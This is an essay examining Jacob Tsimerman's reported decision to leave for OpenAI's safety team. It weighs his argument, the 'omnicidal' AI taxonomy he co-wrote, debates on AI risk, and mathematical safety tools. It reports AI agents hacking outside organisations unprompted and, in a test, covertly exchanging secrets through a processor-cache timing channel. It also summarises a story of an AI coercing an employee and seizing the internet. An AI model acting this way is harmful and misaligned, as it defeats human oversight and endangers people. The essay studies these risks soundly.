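# Jacob Tsimerman's case for doing AI safety research inside OpenAI

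## What Tsimerman announced and the argument he gave

Jacob Tsimerman, a Canadian mathematician and professor at the University of Toronto, is one of the four winners of the 2026 Fields Medal, which is often compared to the Nobel Prize. On 23 July 2026, a few hours after receiving the medal, he told reporters in Philadelphia that he would go to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to work on AI safety. This field covers research and practice meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether or not their makers intended it. By the end of the month he had told a newspaper that no question today matters more than AI safety, and that he personally could work on it best inside a machine learning lab.

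Someone who shares Tsimerman's fear of AI may still think that safety research belongs in a university, a government institute or a charity, or that nobody with such fears should help a company that builds the technology.

Tsimerman, who is 38, is a number theorist who studies questions about whole numbers, usually answering them with tools from other areas of mathematics. He is best known for his work on the André–Oort conjecture, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department's *Jacob Tsimerman Receives 2026 Fields Medal*. The conjecture concerns geometric spaces in which each point represents an entire mathematical object. A few "special" points represent objects with unusually rich arithmetic, and the conjecture is that when many of them appear in the same region, this must be due to the region's geometry. Quanta Magazine's profile of Tsimerman, *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the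 End Before Anyone Else*, describes his approach. The symmetries of the number system lead from one special point to others, and in his Princeton dissertation he worked on showing that there must be at least a certain number of them. Jonathan Pila of Oxford had a method that needed such a supply of points. Tsimerman combined the two to prove an important special case, and in 2021 he, Pila and Ananth Shankar posted a proof of the whole conjecture. He also proved a conjecture of Phillip Griffiths, with Benjamin Bakker and Yohan Brunebarbe. That proof relied on o-minimality, a tool from mathematical logic which, as Thomas explains in *The Fields Medals 2026* (2026), is restricted to shapes that any straight line meets in finitely many points and intervals. Tsimerman is the first scholar at a Canadian institution to win the Fields Medal, according to the University of Toronto's *‘Nobel Prize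 of mathematics’*.

### The press conference and the terms of the move

The International Mathematical Union awarded Fields Medals to Tsimerman, Yu Deng, John Pardon and Hong Wang, announcing them at the opening of its congress, which is held every four years, as the Simons Foundation reported in *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians* (2026). When the winners then met the press, Tsimerman said in answer to a question about AI that he was leaving mathematics to work on AI safety for OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*.

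Reports differ on whether Tsimerman resigned from the University of Toronto or took a leave, but a leave is much more likely. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, wrote for BetaKit that he was leaving the university, and mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), a notice for a podcast interview, also described him as leaving his professorship. But Freiberger and Thomas (2026), in *ICM 2026*, called the step temporary and said he remains a professor at Toronto. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, wrote in September that he had taken a leave from the university. Scientific American used both descriptions, "leaving mathematics" in the text and a "leave from academia" in a photo caption. The reports that deal most directly with his university post agree on a leave, and Hemmadi still described him as a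 Toronto professor six weeks after the announcement.

Rieger reported that Tsimerman would go to San Francisco "in the coming weeks", but gave no date. Coda Story, an international news outlet, reported that he would work on OpenAI's safety team, and the podcast notice names the same team. None of these accounts gives a job title, a project or the length of the leave. Freiberger and Thomas wrongly named Google DeepMind as his employer; the other accounts all name OpenAI.

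Whether he resigned or took leave matters to the argument. Resigning would require him to believe that OpenAI will remain the right place for him for many years, whereas taking leave would require him to believe this only for the period ahead and would let him return to his post if he was wrong or found he could not do the work he came for.

### What the terms mean

A system such as ChatGPT is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers set up a training process that adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well on examples and tests they have chosen. They do not write the model's behaviour line by line. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model, whereas someone with only a chat window can type questions and read the replies.

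Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Tsimerman's reported phrase, "machine learning lab", is broader and also covers a university group that trains small models, but his choice of OpenAI shows that he meant a frontier lab. Frontier labs also have internal models, which they use themselves but have not released. Outsiders generally learn only what the lab decides to tell them about these models.

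Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make a system pursue what its developers and users intend. The rest of AI safety covers harms that a perfectly obedient system could still cause, such as breaking into a hospital's computers because a criminal asked it to. Hacking without being asked is a failure of alignment. Rieger reported that in the weeks before Tsimerman's move, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which internal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked outside organisations without explicit instruction.

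### What he said, and in whose words

Much of what circulated in July and August about Tsimerman's reasons was a reporter's wording. His own statements are fewer, and they deal more with the danger of AI and the future of mathematics than with why he chose OpenAI.

Quanta Magazine's profile of Tsimerman, published on the day of the medal and before the announcement, does not mention a move to OpenAI, but it contains a good part of his reasoning. "I think AI will be better than mathematicians at doing math within two years," he told the magazine. He had stopped taking graduate students because a student who began a conventional project now might be training for a career that would no longer exist. He was spending less time on classical research and was organising events to prepare mathematicians for the change. His own research had moved towards AI safety. The magazine paraphrased him as saying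 that mathematicians could help to understand how systems of AI agents behave and prove that such systems will not act in unintended ways. "The risks are super high, the stakes are super high," he said, and they required "a very high level of assurance".

When he first appeared on X in early May, Tsimerman wrote that many people enjoy mathematics mainly for the problem solving, and that many of them might not want to carry on if this disappeared. Quanta Magazine's profile presents him as one of those people.

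Later in the week of the congress, Tsimerman told Scientific American of his warnings, "I've been saying this for a while." He added, "People just haven't been listening." He repeated that AI would overtake mathematicians at research "very shortly". The article's closest explanation for his choice of a company is the reporter's own statement that he hopes to build guardrails against harm from AI from inside the industry. He kept to mathematics in his Fields Medal lecture, a few days after the ceremony. Freiberger and Thomas quote him as believing that "some version of maths as it exists today will be lost", and adding that it was all right to grieve for it.

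Tsimerman's most repeated statement comes from an interview with the *Toronto Star*, but it has circulated as a paraphrase. In a BetaKit story on 31 July, Rieger wrote that Tsimerman ranks AI safety above every other question of our time and that, for him, a machine learning lab is the best place to work on it. The short description that appears when someone shares a link to the story leaves out "for him", which turns a statement about his own situation into advice for everyone in the field.

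On Tuesday 28 July, in the week after he announced that he was joining OpenAI, Tsimerman posted on X that he was happy to see an open letter from employees of frontier AI companies. Rieger described the letter as calling for the United States to build infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development.

About ten days after the medal he recorded a long conversation for the podcast *Theories of Everything*. According to the show notes, he explains why he is leaving academia "temporarily" for OpenAI's safety team and why he is grieving even as he does it. The notes list segments on the risks of unrestricted optimisation, an "AI Safety Manhattan Project" and the ethics of giving an elite access to frontier models. They also link to the website of the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The notes show that the conversation covered large public projects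 and at least one employer other than a company, but the labels are the host's and don't show what Tsimerman thought of either. Coda Story asked both him and OpenAI for comment for an article of 27 August, a month after the announcement, and neither responded.

### The argument as a set of premises

Put together from these statements, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI safety is the most important issue of our time.
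2. A mathematician such as Tsimerman can contribute to it.
3. The best place for him to do that work is inside a machine learning lab.
4. OpenAI is an acceptable lab to do it in.

Therefore he should take leave from Toronto and work on AI safety at OpenAI.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the argument as it stands. A surgeon may believe that climate change is the most important issue of our time, and be able to contribute something to it, but still do more good by remaining a surgeon. The argument needs a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference a person's choice makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. Tsimerman's work on AI safety would have to do more good than the mathematics he gives up, and more than the work of whoever would have taken the position at OpenAI without him.

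His forecast about mathematics helps justify the move. If AI will outdo human mathematicians within two years, the theorems Tsimerman would prove in that time are worth less than they once would have been, because a machine would soon find them anyway. He therefore gives up less by leaving, and a fairly modest contribution to safety is enough to justify it. If the forecast is wrong, the argument can still hold, but his contribution to safety has to be larger. He does not seem to have put the point in these terms, but it is the most natural link between the two subjects he spoke about most freely that summer.

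Tsimerman has defended the importance of AI safety at greater length than the other three premises. The year before, he had co-written a paper on what it calls "omnicidal" futures, in which AI leads to the deaths of most or all of humanity. The premise that AI safety is the most important problem is stronger than his decision requires. Someone who ranked nuclear war or pandemics higher could still accept the conclusion if AI safety were important enough and suited Tsimerman's abilities better. He has also given reasons why mathematicians can contribute, chiefly the ones about agents and proofs in Quanta Magazine.

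There is much less argument for the claim about the lab. The *Toronto Star* paraphrase states it but, at least in Rieger's summary, does not defend it. Scientific American's remark about guardrails gives an aim, but a person could pursue that aim at a regulator or a university. There are several possible reasons to join a lab. An employee may be able to study internal models and their weights. A safety researcher on the staff may be able to change what the company builds or when it releases it. A newcomer to machine learning may learn faster among the people who train the largest models. Any of these could be true without the others. The case based on access weakens if a lab opens its models to outsiders, and the case based on influence depends on whether managers listen. None of the printed interviews and reports from July and August quotes Tsimerman choosing among these reasons.

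The words "for him" narrow the claim and make it easier to defend. Tsimerman has unusual freedom: a professorship to return to, a reputation that does not depend on OpenAI's opinion of him, and training that few safety researchers share. A doctoral student who needs to publish, or a researcher whose career would depend on one employer, could accept his whole argument and still reasonably stay outside. If all the capable safety researchers worked for the labs, nobody outside would be competent to check the labs' claims about their own models. The next researcher might therefore do more good at a university, even if Tsimerman does more at OpenAI. None of his reported remarks contradict this, and in September he co-founded an independent institute for mathematicians who want to work on AI safety.

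Tsimerman left unstated why he chose OpenAI over other labs. Everything he reportedly said about where to work concerns labs in general, and would equally support a move to Anthropic or to Google DeepMind, which Freiberger and Thomas mistakenly named as his employer. To justify choosing OpenAI, he would have to believe that the company gives its safety researchers the access and freedom that make a lab worth joining, and that his presence there does not cause harm that outweighs his research. The agents that hacked outside organisations can be used to argue for or against joining, because they show that the problems he wants to study are arising inside OpenAI and also that the company's precautions had failed.

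His post about the open letter is the best clue to how he may see the matter, since someone who expected safety researchers inside the labs to be enough would have little reason to want an outside mechanism for slowing the whole industry. On the most charitable reading, he was claiming only that a lab is where he personally can do the most useful research, and that the power to stop or slow a lab has to lie outside it. That position is consistent and requires little trust in OpenAI, but it holds only if the value of his research outweighs whatever help and credibility the company gains when a Fields medallist joins.

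## Whether AI safety is the most important issue of our time

An issue can be the most important one because of how much people could lose, how likely the loss is, how soon it could come, or how much one more researcher could do about it. Problems can rank differently on these measures. Suppose a disease kills half a million people a year and will keep doing so for twenty years unless someone finds a cure, while a new technology has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people over the same period. The technology could kill far more people, but the disease is certain and already here. The disease also has the higher expected toll (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability), at ten million against eight million. Someone who also cares about the generations who would never live after an extinction will still put the technology first. And if a hundred thousand people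 already study the disease and only a few hundred study the technology, a newcomer may be able to do more about the technology, regardless of which has the higher expected toll.

Tsimerman's reported remark does not show which measure he had in mind. His paper on the subject discusses how large the loss could be and how it could happen.

### Five ways in which AI could kill everyone

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes several routes to omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. Tsimerman and Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote it because people who hear that AI might cause extinction keep asking "But how?" They also wrote it because anyone who raises such scenarios can seem eccentric, even when others in the room privately find them believable.

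They sort the possibilities into five branches, based on whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. One branch covers unintentional omnicide. The other four cover killing intended by a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. The intent need not be to kill everyone, so a war that one country starts against another and that ends up killing almost all humans counts as intentional. A scenario that fits several branches goes into the first one it matches.

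Each branch has one story. The story for the unintentional branch begins in 2026, when companies let language models handle their correspondence and customers become annoyed if they reach a human. From 2027 humanoid robots do laundry, accounts and deliveries, and soon they make up about 2% of the human-shaped figures in big cities. They listen patiently and keep secrets, and many people come to think of them as friends. By 2028 or 2029 people are arguing about whether robots are sentient, often with robots that have been trained to argue that they are sentient. More and more places give robots legal rights. Politicians promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend. The economy improves, and some countries let AI systems hold office.

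In the story, robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They soon produce and buy most of the economy's output, and they outnumber human voters. Land earns more under solar panels than under crops, so food becomes scarce, and pollution that does not harm machines spreads. People protest, but they have neither money nor votes, and the machines kill those who turn violent. Most of the others starve within a few years of the end of farming. Nobody decides to wipe out humanity, and many of the early steps benefit the people who take them.

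In the story about states, robots have made countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from war. They let fleets of tens of millions of drones guard their borders, with red lines written into the software. When one side crosses a line, the drones attack automatically and cross another, and leaders who try to stop the escalation look weak at home. In the story about institutions, robotics companies drift into armed conflict with their own governments, until one company releases a pathogen and tries to bargain with its private vaccine. In the story about individuals, terrorists rehearse a worldwide attack in realistic simulations until they have removed every point of failure.

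The last story is the only one in which an AI system itself intends to kill. A system that runs a social media service has learned to imitate people and picked up something like their wish to survive. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into stealing the code of a more general AI, and the two systems take over the internet. Some humans side with them and help them win the war that follows. The surviving humans live pleasantly until the machines have built an economy that no longer needs them.

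In the three stories where the intent is human, perfect alignment would not help much, so the taxonomy is largely a case for AI safety work other than alignment. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on how the arrival of human-level AI could go wrong, also warns that a measure against one scenario may amplify another, particularly when choosing between controlling AI tightly and distributing it widely. Keeping the best models in a few hands would hinder the taxonomy's terrorists but strengthen its companies and states. Critch and Tsimerman accept that any means of prevention gives power to someone, but they leave the question of who should have it to others and propose no solutions.

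### What a taxonomy can establish

The five branches cover every possible case by definition, since any omnicide either involves an intent to kill or does not, and any intent has to belong to someone or something. An equally complete list could be made for a harmless technology, so the list's completeness is not evidence that AI is dangerous. The stories support the argument better than the branches do, because a reader can examine each step and ask what would prevent it. But the paper gives no probabilities, and without them it cannot show that AI is a more important problem than any other.

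It is also hard to estimate a probability from how believable the stories are. A long story is unlikely even if every step is plausible. If eight steps each have a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 6% chance. But many different stories end in the same place, and the probability of a branch is the sum of the probabilities of all the stories in it. A reader therefore learns little about the risk of unintentional omnicide from how realistic the robot voters seem.

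Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain similarly that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on vague theory, parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a stake in the question, since they say their critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. The complaint is weaker against the taxonomy than against the book, because a story is a reasonable way to show that something could happen, while the book's title makes a flat prediction. The complaint does apply to anyone who cites the taxonomy as proof that the danger is likely.

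After Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the taxonomy spread widely online, and the blog Grey Enlightenment objected to the attention in *The AI Experts Who Couldn't Predict AI*. The post argues that the medal is irrelevant if the arguments do not convince, that the paper reads like something from LessWrong, an internet forum where people have long debated AI risk, and that credentials and fame are poor guides to who can forecast. The post is right about the medal, which Tsimerman won for number theory, but this does not affect how plausible the scenarios are. Its point about forecasting is more doubtful for groups of experts. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when machines would manage various tasks, and Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, credits them with predicting an AI revolution that nobody else saw coming. That is some reason to listen to surveys of experts,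 but a much weaker reason to defer to any single famous person.

### His two-year forecast

Tsimerman predicted in a July interview that AI would overtake mathematicians within two years, a forecast that can be tested fairly soon. According to 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news article about his move, he had given a similar timetable earlier in the year in an interview with the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, where he rejected five years in favour of two.

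AI had advanced quickly by the time of the July interview. In 2025, according to Quanta Magazine, AI systems still struggled with high-school competition problems. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians widely considered the result good enough for a top journal. A few days before the medal ceremony, 量子位 reported, a student of Tsimerman's who works at Anthropic used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in one night. The conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial formula can undo another, had been open for 87 years.

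The pace increased after he spoke. Be Giant's *Is this the end of math as we know it?* (2026) recounts that on 6 October OpenAI released 372 results on open questions in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI said it had obtained them with a single prompt to a single AI agent. In November AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists it among several major results within ten days. Others included proofs that separate important classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and solutions to combinatorial conjectures. A 16-year-old found some of these solutions by running her own AI system from a laptop.

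Four months into the two years, Tsimerman's forecast looks cautious when it comes to proving or disproving existing conjectures. It is still open whether the forecast will hold for the rest of mathematicians' work, which includes deciding which questions are worth asking and building theories around the answers. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the machines' results. Still, Tsimerman was early and specific, and he has been right so far, which is a better record than Grey Enlightenment would have us expect from a famous expert.

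### Why mathematics says more about speed than about danger

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because answers are easy to check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer can confirm that every step of an argument follows, and OpenAI supplied Lean versions for 42% of its main October results. A system can try a huge number of approaches and keep those that pass, without waiting for a laboratory or hurting anyone when it fails. The same is true of much programming and some AI research, so the results of 2026 are good evidence that AI will soon be very capable there too. They are weaker evidence about medicine or politics. Michael Groechenig, a mathematician at the University of Toronto Mississauga, told Be Giant that the companies are counting on people to confuse skill at mathematics with intelligence. He added that AI cannot currently offer reasonable solutions to urgent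 problems such as cancer and climate change.

The chance of a catastrophe from very capable AI within ten years is the chance that such AI arrives in that time multiplied by the chance that, once it exists, it leads to catastrophe. Suppose that the news from mathematics raises someone's estimate of the first number from 30% to 90%. If the second number is 10%, the overall risk rises from 3% to 9%, but if the second number is one in ten thousand, the overall risk stays below one in ten thousand. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is almost no evidence about the second number, which depends on what the systems try to do, what people let them control and how well others can stop them. It is relevant only indirectly, in that people have less time to prepare if powerful AI comes sooner.

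Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people worried about AI often make together. The first is that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, the second is that this will quickly produce superintelligence (systems far more capable than any human at almost everything), and the third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Progress in mathematics supports the first claim and, to some extent, the second. The third depends on factories, laws and habits as much as on intelligence. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that the debate about safety should centre on AI that rapidly improves itself. The taxonomy partly supports this doubt, because the drone war it describes would require only large automated armies and badly written red lines.

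### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known alternative to the superintelligence view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products, and they argue that the later stages are slow even when the first is fast. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers before they benefited much. Product development is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero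 took a few hours to teach itself to play chess better than any human, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades of cautious road testing.

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about danger on the difference between capability and power. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but they think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe. They consider this a better plan than letting systems become powerful and relying on alignment to keep them friendly. If they are right, the first premise of Tsimerman's argument is much weaker, because AI would be one serious problem among several and most of the remedies would be outside the labs.

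Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, refines the position and makes it easier to see where it could fail. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. They concede that slow adoption does not protect against deliberate misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They propose to counter misuse through resilience, which means screening orders for synthetic biological material, tracking dangerous substances, and helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and repair weaknesses in their computers. They argue that restricting the models themselves would gain a few months at most, because open-weight models, which anyone can download, are that close behind the best closed ones. They expect a rough transition and admit that the American government is bad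 at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires.

Narayanan (2026) made the other qualification in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July. He said that the framework holds unless there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. He takes that possibility seriously but does not worry about it much. Many people who fear AI expect exactly such a break. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. It also denies that people can keep control of such systems without aligning them. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people wish it were true, a wish that the reply's author admits to sharing.

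The evidence since the essay appeared is mixed. Thompson himself found that economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages are rising even in jobs that seemed easy to automate, which fits slow adoption. But Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that relatively few real-world intellectual tasks would be like chess, where AI far outperforms humans, and proving theorems now looks like one of them. They named two better tests of their view, predicting political events and persuading people to act against their own interests, where they expect AI to gain no meaningful advantage over trained humans. If it does gain one, their confidence that people can keep AI from gaining power will be harder to share.

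### Those who put present harms first

Many critics object that talk of extinction distracts from what AI is already doing. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and the use of AI in war, while technology executives become extremely rich. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions from people in the field have been wrong and that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable commentator. In a second article, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he describes extinction by AI as a story that the industry has imposed. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports the technology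 critic Paris Marx's view that apocalyptic scenarios make the companies' products seem more powerful and their ordinary harms seem smaller.

This explanation fits a chief executive better than it fits Tsimerman, who co-wrote the taxonomy as a professor in Toronto, a year before he announced that he was joining OpenAI. It is a reason to be careful with what he says about AI once he works there, but a company's interest in spreading a claim doesn't make the claim false. Wennerberg, who does not advocate the apocalyptic view, presumes that safety researchers honestly believe what they say, although they could still be mistaken.

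The disagreement about priorities remains even if everyone is sincere. Present harms come first if certainty is the measure. Extinction would be far worse, but nobody knows how likely it is, and reasonable people differ on how much attention an uncertain danger deserves while others are suffering now. Critch and Tsimerman say that leaving other ethical problems out of their paper is not a judgement of how much those problems matter. Some of the concerns also overlap. Lennard wants people to notice automated weapons today, and the taxonomy's story about states begins with those weapons, so work to limit them would serve both causes.

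### What experts estimate

Wennerberg collected two alarming estimates from AI safety researchers. Buck Shlegeris thinks there is perhaps a 20% chance that, within a year, problems with misaligned AI will prevent people from living normally, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years. The estimates are for different events, since most people could survive some of what Shlegeris describes. Both men also chose to work in AI safety, and people are more likely to choose that career if they think the risk is high.

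A wider sample of researchers is less worried, though many still see a serious risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The survey dates from 2023, before any of the results that bear out Tsimerman's forecast. The paper also cautions that expertise in AI research is a different skill from predicting where AI will go.

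Concern also extends well beyond the companies. Critch and Tsimerman cite the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a review of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and many colleagues, which considers both AI-assisted biological and chemical attacks and the loss of human control over AI. They also cite a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction whose signatories include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom they describe as the three most cited AI researchers in history. This makes the concern hard to dismiss as a fringe belief. But no one can calculate a probability of extinction from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, so even an average of many estimates is an educated guess.

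Calling AI safety the most important issue also requires a comparison with other dangers. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, discusses nuclear weapons, engineered biology, climate change and environmental degradation alongside AI, as well as natural cataclysms that have precedents. It gives experts' estimates of likelihood only where they are available. If several of these dangers could end humanity, the size of the loss isn't enough to rank AI first, and AI must also be a more likely or more imminent threat. After 2026, the claim that it is more imminent is the easier one to defend. AI could also make some of the other dangers worse, as it does in the taxonomy, where war and engineered disease cause many of the deaths.

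It is therefore reasonable to count AI safety among the most important issues of our time, but the evidence does not establish that it is the most important one. Tsimerman's decision can still be justified if it isn't, provided that a number theorist can help with the field's unsolved problems.

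## What a mathematician can add to AI safety

Tsimerman expects mathematicians to help by studying how groups of AI agents behave, proving that a system will not act in unintended ways, and explaining how a trained network reaches its decisions. He discussed the first two with Quanta Magazine in July. Cohen (2026) reports in *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI*, a Wall Street Journal profile, that he also wants to understand an AI's decisions. Cohen describes his new job as a research position and writes that he does not see the move as leaving mathematics behind.

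In *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, an essay that TIME published on 30 November, Tsimerman (2026) calls mathematics critical to understanding the theoretical foundation of a technology "in a precise, reproducible, and rigorous way". This is a more modest aim than the very high level of assurance he asked for in July, because people can understand how a system works without being able to prove that it will never fail.

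Interpretability, the study of what a model has learned and how it reaches its outputs, is a good example of such understanding. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. By studying its weights, they found that the network had learned on its own to turn each number into an angle and combine the angles with the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. A number theorist would recognise this as a Fourier transform. The researchers tested their finding by deleting those parts of the calculation, which ruined the answers, and separately deleting everything else, which did not.

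That task had one right answer and a theory mathematicians already knew. A chatbot has learned languages, laws and jokes, for which there may be no simple formula. The essay *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?* argues for more theoretical work but warns against reducing ideas such as abstraction or elegance to a precise mathematical stand-in. It compares them to positional thinking in chess, which a formal model can describe without being the same thing.

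### The parts of a proved guarantee

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It takes a model of the system, a specification of what the system must do, assumptions about its environment, and a proof that connects them. The model comes first, as a tutorial by the research group Ink & Switch explains. The tutorial represents a gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory as networks in which tokens move from place to place.

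Suppose an AI system decides when tankers deliver oxygen to a hospital. In the model, the hospital's tank holds ten days' supply and a tanker arrives within three days of an order. The specification requires the tank to always hold at least one day's supply. The assumption about the environment is that the hospital never uses oxygen faster than normal. A simple program monitors the tank and places an order when four days' supply is left, unless the AI has already placed one. The AI cannot cancel orders. The proof is that at least four days' supply remains when an order is placed and the hospital uses at most three days' supply before the tanker arrives, so at least one day's supply is left.

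Nobody has to look inside the AI to prove this, because the simple program acts no matter what the AI does. But if an epidemic doubles the hospital's use of oxygen, four days' supply lasts two days and the tank is empty when the tanker arrives. The proof's reasoning is correct, but its assumption about oxygen use was false.

A model can also leave out something that matters. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 478*, Clark (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI put agents in separate virtual machines and asked them to exchange secrets without a network connection or shared files. One agent encoded a message by pushing chosen data out of the processor's cache, a small fast memory, and another read it by timing how long the data took to reload. Someone who had modelled only networks and files could have given a valid proof that the agents were unable to communicate, but it would not have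 applied to the real machine because the model left out the cache.

The specification is just as easy to get wrong. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor remind mathematicians in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a certificate from Lean, the proof-checking language, shows only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, if the hospital's specification refers to the reading on the gauge, a broken gauge that always reads "full" will satisfy it.

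### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can often change the label that an image classifier gives a picture, such as "panda", by altering the picture too slightly for a person to notice. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how much protection a simple remedy called randomised smoothing gives. It leaves the original classifier unchanged. A computer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means stronger noise.

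Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. The function Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into standard deviations. Now let an attacker change the picture by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all its colour values. In the worst case, the winner's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ) and the runner-up's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). The winner keeps its lead as long as Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ is larger than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ. Solving for r shows that the label cannot change if r is smaller than

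R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverse values are about 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16.

This holds for any classifier, however large or poorly understood, and for every attack within that distance, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. No amount of testing could establish that. The computer has to estimate p_A from a sample, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and accepted a one in a thousand chance of error.

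But 1.16 is a small distance. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, turning a single black pixel white changes the image by √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. The guarantee also applies to wrong labels. If a smoothed classifier labels a tumour as harmless, it is guaranteed to keep doing so when the scan changes slightly.

The proof works because "the label stays the same" and "the distance between two pictures" have exact definitions. "Do no harm" has no such definition, and whether an output does harm depends on how people use it. The same paragraph of chemistry can help a student pass an exam and help a poisoner. To prove that a chatbot does no harm, someone would have to define harm for every situation the chatbot might affect, and then model how its words change what people do. The guarantee would not cover any harm the definition left out.

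Mathematicians cannot write that definition alone. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a safety guarantee would have to combine ideas from four groups. Specialists in formal methods check whether a system meets its requirements, and researchers who study how people interact with AI work out which guarantees people need. The third group designs learning algorithms, and the fourth builds the large models.

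### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance to powerful AI. David Dalrymple proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), written for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he wrote with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, developed the idea. Their design has a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. If certainty is out of reach, the proof may only put a limit on the probability of harm.

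Andrew Dickson objected later that year in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as the model behind it is accurate. For the dangers people fear most, such as an engineered virus, nobody has an accurate enough model of the human body or could measure all the starting conditions it would need. A proof about a program also doesn't show that a particular machine is running that program, so someone would have to keep inspecting the hardware.

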